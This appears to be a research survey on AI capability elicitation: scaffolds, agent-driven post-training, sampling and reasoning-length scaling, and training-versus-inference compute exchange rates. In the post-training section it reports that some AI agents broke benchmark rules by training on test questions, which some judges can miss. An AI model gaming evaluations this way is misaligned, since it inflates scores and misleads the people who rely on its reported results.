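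| Withhold the final evaluation until the agent has used 95% of its labels | Nearly all labels used, many of them wasted on large batches of old prompts |
| Save each submission and tell the agent to work harder | In 13 of 15 runs the agent declared that it had run out of ideas, on average with over half its labels left |
| Replace the agent at each submission with a fresh one that gets its files and a summary | More labels used, and among the highest scores |
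| Compress the agent's history every 40,000 tokens | More labels used, and among the highest scores |

The prompt and the fresh agents together roughly doubled scores at every budget. With 1,000 labels, adding only the statement that the task was learnable raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412. A manager agent that divided the budget among assistants didn't help, and neither did a long instruction to try really hard.

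The two methods that worked best both shorten what the agent has to read, which seems to make it keep working for longer. They also use more tokens. With 1,000 labels, where agents already used most of the budget, these methods still raised scores, but the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens. The gain per token was the same as without the resets, so the scaffold helped mainly by letting agents work productively for longer.

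The effect of the prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt gave the agent information about the task as well as encouragement. It said that a score of around 9 was within reach and that 4 was far from the best. Nobody could truthfully give that hint on an open research problem. The study shows that default settings can leave an agent at half the score it could reach, but all its results come from five hidden judges of poetry, so the factor of two may not carry over to software or science.

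### Post-training done by agents

Elicitation needs fewer engineer hours if agents can do it. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 chip, with no starter code. The agents chose their own data and methods. The study covered seven benchmarks and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

| Model tested | Weighted average score |
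|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model shown a few solved examples | 18.1% |
| Base model after training by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| The developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.1% |

Without any training, adding solved examples to the prompt and using a plainer prompt format gives about two-thirds of the best agent's improvement. Rank and colleagues expect scores up to about 30% to be fairly easy to reach, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. Higher scores probably require reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's outputs. The agents rarely tried these methods and all relied mainly on fine-tuning with worked examples. Only the Claude agents used any reinforcement learning.

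The return to extra time fell faster for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. After one hour, agents had reached 10% to 12%. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while Codex Max kept improving up to the ten-hour limit. Many agents finished early, as in the poetry task. When the researchers allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

Agents sometimes train a model to a higher score on a narrow target than its developer did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version. Google had to make a generally useful model, while the agent only had to do well on one test. The comparison also needs some care because this agent broke the rules on BFCL with three of the four base models by training on the test questions. The benchmark's automatic judge gives such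 runs the base model's score, but it can miss violations. Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, had 12 violations in 84 runs.

Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | Weighted average | Function calling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
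| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| The developer | 44.8% | 84.0% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. In March, Opus 4.6 closed 36% across all four base models, though the base model in the GPT-5.6 Sol result may be easier than average. Much of the remaining gap is in writing, where no program can check the answer.

Such work is already cheap. In one run, Opus 4.5 raised Gemma-3-4B's score on a coding test from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours, for $4.62 in model use and at most about $30 in chip time. Agents can build scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49% to about 76%. With the best of these scaffolds, it outscored the larger, unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four benchmarks.

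### Why separate gains do not add up

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and each of two techniques, used alone, lets it solve 20 of the 60 it failed. Using both brings the total to 60 if they fix the same failures, 80 if they fix different ones, and about 73 if the overlap is random. Some tasks may need both techniques at once, in which case the combination does better than the separate tests suggest.

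Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements in *Beyond the Model*. They added parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold for software work, and tested two strong open models on ProgramBench, which requires writing whole programs from scratch.

| Added to the minimal scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
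| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Compression of the agent's history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts, including planning, written skills and general helpers | +7.4 | +6.2 |

For Qwen3.7-Max, the separate gains from the scaffold's two best parts add up to 10.5 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.4. The two gains may overlap, but the shortfall could also come from other parts of the scaffold that lower the score when used alone. Either way, adding up published gains doesn't reliably predict the combined gain.

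Compression lowered scores here because the agent lost details it needed later, but it was among the best changes in the poetry task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a similar method to let agents work through 50 million tokens on cybersecurity tasks, and success rates rose substantially with the larger budget. Whether compression helps seems to depend on how much of the history the agent still needs.

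Techniques can also strengthen each other. In the poetry task, the scaffold changes helped more when the agent had also read that the task was learnable. In the 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from cleaner fine-tuning data on mathematics tests at over 67, or over 2,000 when combined with a majority vote among many answers. On broader science tests, adding the vote raised the estimate only from about 5 to over 6.

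These experiments suggest that the largest gains come early, from teaching a model to follow instructions and use tools. Later changes typically add a few points each, and some lower scores, though one well-chosen sentence can still triple a score late in the process. None of the studies plots scores against engineer hours, so exactly how returns change with effort is unknown.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

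If better models needed less help, scaffold gains would shrink over time. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 point both ways:

| Tasks and scaffold | Weaker model | Gain in points | Stronger model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Verified), OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5 |
| Fixing bugs (SWE-bench Pro), OpenCode | Qwen3-Max | about 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |
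| Writing whole programs (ProgramBench), OpenCode | Earlier Qwen models | no consistent gain | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.8 |

In all three rows, Hu and colleagues measure the gain over mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold, helped the early DeepSeek-R1 very little, helped DeepSeek's middle models more, and gave its strongest model only 0.6 points. This suggests that weak models can't use a complicated scaffold and that strong ones don't need it for familiar work. On harder tasks, stronger models benefit most. This would explain why gains shrink on bug fixing, which developers may also have trained for directly, and grow on newer and more open-ended tasks.

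On long inputs, stronger models also tend to gain less from scaffolds, but the pattern is loose. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) compared each model's score when answering directly with its score using its best scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B gained 38.5 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8, from 60% to 68%. General ability explains only part of the difference, since Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 15 points and GLM-5.3 gained 33, although both started near 10%. On one task, a scaffold cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to zero.

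In the most direct test of the question, Starace preregistered the prediction that the strongest models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. The experiment ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 22 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 6 for GPT-5.5. The prediction failed, but the 28-point gap is uncertain because it excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two. The result is better evidence that sensitivity varies between model families than that it grows with ability.

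Specialised scaffolds also don't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds with METR's simple general ones. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in 14.5%. METR notes that the companies built these products for users who check in often, whereas in its tests the agent works without human input. In PostTrainBench, by contrast, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with Codex and 7.7% with OpenCode.

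Scaffolds can affect cost more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that, for a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found that some specialised scaffolds reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, but their data don't show whether such gains change over time.

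When an elicitation gain disappears, the ability behind it may have moved into the model. Step-by-step reasoning was a prompting trick in the 2023 survey, and reasoning models now do it without being prompted. The same may happen with automated post-training. Several groups have built scaffolds that raise scores on PostTrainBench, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks meant to train that skill into the model. There may be limits to how much a model can learn to do without a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that doing a scaffold's work internally takes a larger model, or more reasoning steps, than answering each of the scaffold's separate questions.

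Forecasters therefore can't simply add an elicitation gain measured on an old model to a new model's score. For example, multiplying a 2026 reasoning model's training compute by the survey's factor of 9 for step-by-step prompting would count the same improvement twice.

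## Returns to computation while the model runs

Inference compute can go into one longer attempt at a task (serial scaling) or into many separate attempts from which a person or program picks one (parallel scaling). A longer attempt stops helping once the model has nothing useful left to try. Extra attempts help only as long as the person or program can tell which one is right.

### Many attempts at the same problem

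If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because the model fails overall only if it fails k times in a row. With p at 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 attempts and 99.4% after 100. Each further attempt multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, so failure disappears much faster than under a power law.

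Across whole benchmarks, by contrast, coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) rises slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), it kept rising on mathematics and programming problems as models went from one attempt per problem to as many as 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, a tiny model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

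Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow curve to the mixture of problems. Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems have a 50% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have 5%, an eighth have 0.5%, a sixteenth have 0.05%, and so on. The table shows how much of each group remains unsolved:

| Attempts | 50% group | 5% group | 0.5% group | 0.05% group | All problems |
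|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 95% | 99.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.6% | 61% | 95% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 61% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 5% |

The unsolved share of each group falls to almost nothing within about two tenfold increases in attempts, before the next group's share has fallen much. The total unsolved share therefore only halves with each tenfold increase, a power law with an exponent of 0.30. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for a large number of attempts k, the unsolved share falls as 1/k^b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. On 128 MATH problems, the average failure rate fell as a power law even though the rate on single problems fell exponentially.

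The exponent thus describes how difficulty is spread across a benchmark's problems for one model. Without a tail of very hard problems, coverage would rise steeply. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, coverage levels off below 100%. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts. The rule also reduces the computation needed for forecasts, since a modest number of attempts can reveal the spread of success rates. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent this way with about a tenth of the usual error.

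### Choosing the right attempt

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right. A user has to act on one answer and can't choose a right one if none was sampled, so coverage is the upper limit on the share of problems the user can get right. Reaching that limit requires a reliable way to check the answers.

How reliable it has to be depends on how rare success is. Suppose a checker accepts every right attempt and also a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes any accepted attempt. With many attempts, the chance that it is right approaches

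p/(p + (1 − p)f)

If p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is 1%, and the checker accepts every correct attempt, then 9% of accepted attempts are correct when it also accepts a tenth of wrong ones, 50% when it accepts a hundredth, and 91% when it accepts a thousandth. More attempts can't raise accuracy above these levels, because correct and wrong acceptances grow in the same proportion. Rare successes keep raising coverage, but they are of little use unless the checker accepts wrong attempts even less often than the model produces correct ones.

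Majority voting needs no checker, but it only picks the most common answer. If 30% of attempts are right and 40% share the same mistake, more votes make the mistake more certain to win. As attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best result from voting or from a model trained to score answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 right answers to easier word problems and found over 90% of it valid, so a better checker would have sound reasoning to use.

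The gap is also large on longer tasks. At Carnegie Mellon University, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built General AgentBench from 496 tasks in seven existing benchmarks. The agent gets one pool of 301 tools for all of them, and has to work out which ones a task needs. Five models from 2025 made up to four attempts at each task. Each model then compared its own attempts in pairs, keeping the better one each time, until one remained. Averaging the published figures over the five models gives:

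| Kind of task | One attempt | Coverage with four attempts | Chosen attempt | Share of the possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19% | 30% | 24% | about half |
| Code | 17% | 30% | 25% | about two-thirds |
| Reasoning over long documents | 38% | 59% | 43% | about a quarter |
| Tool use | 52% | 66% | 52% | none |

Using GPT-5 as a stronger judge didn't close the gap. It was generally worse at recognising correct work than the models that had produced it, and it rejected some right answers even when it had only one attempt to judge. Li and colleagues suggest that models are better at assessing work done in their own way. The judges also worked from written records of the attempts, and one that could rerun the work might do better. In a smaller test with up to 16 attempts, coverage kept rising but the gap remained.

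The study also reports majority votes, but for code these are based on how many attempts pass the benchmark's hidden tests, which a user could not run. The pairwise figures are better evidence of how much repeated attempts help in practice, at least for models of that generation.

### Longer attempts

On questions with short answers, accuracy typically rises with the logarithm of reasoning tokens and then flattens. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They made it continue if it started to stop early, and made it answer when it reached the limit.

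| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | – |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 4.8 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 8.7 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 7.3 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 1.1 |

On harder questions, accuracy levels off at longer reasoning lengths. On MATH, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 19 open models, found the same pattern across benchmarks, with accuracy leveling off early on school-level problems and much later on AIME and graduate-level science questions.

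Agents can use far more tokens, because they act, see the result and try something else. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models at AISI with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per task. When an agent's history grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. Each stretch of reasoning could last at most 16,000 tokens. The task budgets count tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, so an agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of history at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens from rereading alone.

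On cybersecurity tasks, models now benefit from runs of tens of millions of tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and the newest models kept improving beyond 100 million. In a simulated attack on a company network, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of tokens, and going from 10 million to 100 million raised performance by up to 59%. In the longest example in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch and made progress that earlier models could not.

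AISI's explanation for the steady rise resembles the one for repeated attempts. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a human would take on the task, raised to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times longer needs five to ten times the tokens. A larger budget therefore lets the agent complete longer tasks, and if tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of their length, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14.

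Results on General AgentBench are much less favourable. Li and colleagues told agents to keep working whenever they tried to stop before a set length. Averaged over five models, accuracy on code rose from 14% at 64,000 tokens of history to 20% at 96,000, then fell to 15% at 128,000. On tool use it fell from 45% at 64,000 to 37% at 128,000.

The contrast is partly due to the models, since AISI tested stronger ones and let them summarise their history. Scoring also contributes. AISI's curves count a task as solved from the first correct submission onwards, even if the agent later replaces it, so they can never fall. General AgentBench scores the final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs without feedback by only the first or last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. Some of the measured return to long runs is therefore coverage again, which benefits users only if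 they can recognise the right submission.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning most clearly harms accuracy on tasks designed to mislead. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on counting two objects, such as an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probability puzzles inserted into the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In the transcripts, models identify the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers.

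The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. First, they asked models for more or less reasoning. Second, they gave no instructions about length, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both comparisons, which is good evidence that length itself caused the decline. DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the second comparison. This is much weaker evidence, because a model that is already confused may write more.

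The harm from longer reasoning also depended on the model and the distraction. When the distraction was computer code, OpenAI's o3 improved as it was asked to reason more. When the task was predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on plausible but wrong clues, though giving them a few solved examples largely fixed the problem. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned.

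Evidence of harm on ordinary problems is weaker. In the AIME experiment, accuracy fell by 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, which is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues also report that, from 12,000 tokens on, 79 answers went from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. Those counts are inconsistent with so small a fall. The late decline in their table is too small to take seriously, though the early rise is large enough.

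Comparisons across problems can mislead in a similar way. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on logic puzzles dropped from 83.8% on trivial ones to 5.7% on the hardest. The models tested wrote several times as many tokens on the hardest puzzles as on the trivial ones. Harder puzzles cause both longer reasoning and more failures, so the pattern doesn't show that stopping earlier would have helped.

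### What reinforcement learning changes

Training can raise the whole curve of accuracy against tokens, make it steeper, or move the point where it flattens. Moving that point can matter most. Suppose a model's accuracy rises 5 points with each doubling of tokens and flattens at 4,000 tokens. If training moves the flattening point to 128,000 tokens, accuracy rises for five more doublings and gains another 25 points, with no change in slope.

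Reinforcement learning probably does this by reinforcing habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach. Without such habits, a model mostly uses extra tokens to repeat or undo earlier work.

In a small experiment with a model that answers questions about sound, *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) shows how much the reward matters. The untrained model's accuracy collapsed as it reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced an erratic curve with no clear benefit from length. When the reward also covered the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose steadily to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless length raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached earlier, at only 35 to 40 tokens. Training can therefore also let a model get the same benefit from fewer tokens, so that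 the curve flattens sooner.

Released models show both effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made good use of much longer outputs than its predecessor, while o3 matched o1 with fewer tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) grouped public benchmark results by half-year and found diminishing returns in every period. The number of tokens at the best score generally grew over time, but the slope of the curves showed no steady trend. Each curve combines results from different models, so it mixes the effect of tokens with differences in model quality. In AISI's controlled set-up, newer models did gain faster once they began to succeed, except on health questions. The evidence for later flattening in newer models is therefore more consistent than the evidence for steeper slopes.

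Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and larger inference budgets all arrived within the same few months.

The same training tends to make repeated attempts less useful, because more attempts add little when a model usually succeeds on its first.

### How the return depends on the task

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much scores on each benchmark rise when the token budget increases from the highest level evaluators typically use to a much larger one. The budget increases differ widely in size, so the last column shows each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

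| Benchmark | Kind of task | Rise in budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics, with code | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, without tools | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
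| HealthBench | Medical advice, without tools | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by 1.3 points when the budget grew by about a third. The gain per tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, though both figures are uncertain. FrontierMath had only 12 problems in this test, and its gain varied widely between models.

Formal proofs are the best fit for extra inference because a program such as Lean can check every attempt, accepting a proof only if each step follows. Almost no wrong attempt gets through, so the score is the share of problems for which the model produces at least one correct proof. The remaining risk is that someone has translated the problem into Lean incorrectly.

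Code tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions listed as correct, and that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results. Rejecting correct solutions mostly increases the number of attempts needed. Accepting wrong ones is worse because it limits the success rate however many attempts the model makes.

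More reasoning can help a model combine and check the facts it knows, but it can't supply a missing fact. The results of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model are consistent with this. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests both knowledge and reasoning, the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each submission was right, but only 8.3 when they weren't. Someone who could give that feedback would already know the answer, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use, though it still includes right answers that the model later dropped.

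The evidence is weakest for open-ended work. All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. Two or three revisions improved the best version of an answer, but models often went on to replace that version with a worse one. A small, older model graded the answers against doctors' criteria, and it may have missed some improvements. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less wherever feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, but treats this as an open question. The poetry experiment supports the emphasis on feedback, since longer work helped there when a judge scored the poems.

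## Exchange rates between training and running a model

A developer can often reach the same score either by training a strong model that gives short answers or by training one with less compute that generates more text or makes more attempts. On a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, the combinations that reach a given score form a curve of equal performance.

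These curves tend to be L-shaped because each kind of compute stops helping when there is too little of the other. Extra tokens eventually stop raising a model's score, so below some level of training compute, no amount of inference reaches the target. A model also needs some minimum of computation to produce an answer, and further training can't remove that minimum. One kind of compute can replace the other only around the bend, where the exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

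The exchange rate also changes with the level of performance. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, measured this with agents that play the board game Hex and search through possible moves before each turn. For weak play, about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search compute replaced one order of magnitude of training compute, while for strong play, 1.1 orders of magnitude more search replaced 1.6 orders of magnitude of training. Perfect play required a minimum amount of both, so one could no longer be traded for the other.

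### The best split of a budget

A budget is best split when an extra dollar would raise the score equally in training or inference, since otherwise moving money from one to the other would raise the score. If a score rises by 6 points with each doubling of training spending T, and by 3 points with each doubling of lifetime inference spending I, an extra dollar adds about 1.44 × 6/T points in training or 1.44 × 3/I points in inference. These are equal when T is twice I, so two-thirds of the budget should go to training.

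In this example, halving the training budget lowers the score by 6 points and two doublings of inference restore them, so the exchange rate is 2. For any exchange rate x, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives x/(1 + x) as the best share of compute for training. The paper's example also uses an x of 2 and starts with 150 units of compute for training and 150 for inference. Raising training by 26% and cutting inference by 37% leaves performance unchanged but reduces the total from 300 units to about 283. With 200 units for training and 100 for inference, training already has its best share of two-thirds, so no such swap reduces the total.

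If x is between 1 and 2, training should get between half and two-thirds of the compute. Training or inference should get more than ten times as much as the other only if x is above 10 or below 0.1. This is a good argument that developers should spend comparable amounts of compute on training and inference, as long as they can still trade one for the other. Inference may still take most of the compute if a developer has already reduced the compute needed to run its model as far as it can.

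The rule treats the returns to training and inference as independent, but training can also make extra inference more useful. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that training reduces the share of very hard problems, so repeated attempts reduce failures faster. While training still has this effect, the best policy is to put more compute into training than the rule suggests.

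### Estimates from before reasoning models

Villalobos and Atkinson studied several ways of trading the two kinds of compute, including search, repeated attempts and training smaller models for longer. They concluded that the exchange rate depends mostly on the type of task:

| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no specific facts or very narrow skills | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
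| Tasks that divide into steps or easier parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and harmless failures, such as formal proofs | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The first row is the usual rule of thumb that one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Ord states it in reverse in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where ten times the inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute.

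The last row is the least certain. It extrapolates over twice the range of the data, which came from programming problems. On an easier mathematics benchmark, extra attempts stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson also had too little data to fit a curve for step-by-step reasoning, now the main use of inference compute. Their figures are good evidence that a trade exists and that it extends further when answers are easy to check, but weak evidence about the exchange rate for today's models.

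Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on how much the model will be used. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training text. The small model could spend what it saved, in training and in running, on revising its answers or searching among them. If a larger model has M times the parameters, the small one can use this many times its normal inference compute for the same total:

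M + 3(M − 1)/R

R is the number of tokens the model writes over its lifetime, divided by the number in its training text. With M at 14, the formula gives:

| Tokens written per training token (R) | Inference compute the small model can use, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 260 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

The compute saved by training a smaller model allows much more inference per question if the model is used lightly, but adds little per question if it is used heavily. On mathematics problems, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference generally worked better on easy and medium questions or with light use, and the larger model on hard questions or with heavy use. Difficulty is relative to the small model, so a "hard" question is one it almost never gets right.

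### The exchange rate in public benchmark results

Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off in newer models, many of them reasoning models. The analysis combines benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's figures for training compute, which are estimates for most closed models. It groups models into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and averages the ten best scores at each level of output tokens. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert questions and reasoning over long documents.

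Scores flattened as tokens increased, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The post reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both 1.2 and 1.4 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

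The token counts are totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. If each question was run once, they work out to about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question. The same page lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. The exchange rate therefore applies to a score that leading models passed long ago, and it may be much worse near the top score, where the curves have flattened.

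Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If tenfold less training compute came with about 3.2 times fewer parameters, as the Chinchilla law suggests, then 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is half the figure in the post. Developers often don't disclose their models' sizes, so nobody can make this correction properly.

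The width of the bands adds more uncertainty, because two models in bands one order of magnitude apart can differ in training compute by about 3 to 32 times. Averaging the ten best scores also favours bands that contain more models, since the best ten of fifty will usually beat the best ten of twelve. The models also differ in age and training method. If those with more training compute tend to be newer, better data and reinforcement learning may explain part of their advantage, which would make training compute look more useful than it is.

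The analysis is reasonable evidence that training and inference compute still substitute for each other over a limited range, but its figure of 14 is too uncertain to use as a general exchange rate.

### Two models from the same family

A comparison within one model family avoids most of these problems. OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day in 2025. Ruiloba Portilla uses an estimate that the larger took nine times as much compute to train. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The larger uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion, so generating a token with the larger takes only about 1.4 times as much compute.

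Each model has three settings for how long it reasons. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives these scores for the shortest and longest:

| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics, no tools) | 37.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 37.4 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, no tools) | 56.8 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 80.1 |
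| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 4.2 | 10.9 | 5.2 | 14.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 40.4 | 42.5 | 53.0 | 57.6 |

On mathematics, longer reasoning lets the small model make up for almost all of the ninefold difference in training compute. On science, the small model at high effort beats the large one at low effort but scores well below the large one's best. On medical advice, the small model's best score is below the large model's lowest, so at these settings longer reasoning can't substitute for the extra training. OpenAI attributes the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy questions to its size.

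Ruiloba Portilla measured how much each model gains per tenfold increase in tokens, using Artificial Analysis's results at low and high effort. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the large model gained 5.15 times as much as the small one. On τ²-bench, which simulates technical support, the small model gained more. Each slope is calculated from two points, so a ratio can be large because the small model barely improved. Even so, the results differ too much for one exchange rate to cover both kinds of task.

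The large model's advantage per token was generally bigger on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks, because extra tokens are a poor substitute for training if a small model gains little from them. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models' gains at large token budgets came mainly from solving more tasks, and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens. Ruiloba Portilla, however, concludes from the large model's advantage that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks.

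### A worked budget

A developer has to choose a model's size and training length before anyone uses it, so the choice depends on expected demand. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the cost of running the model to the usual training cost. With N parameters, D training tokens and D_inf tokens processed in use, lifetime compute is

6ND + 2N × D_inf

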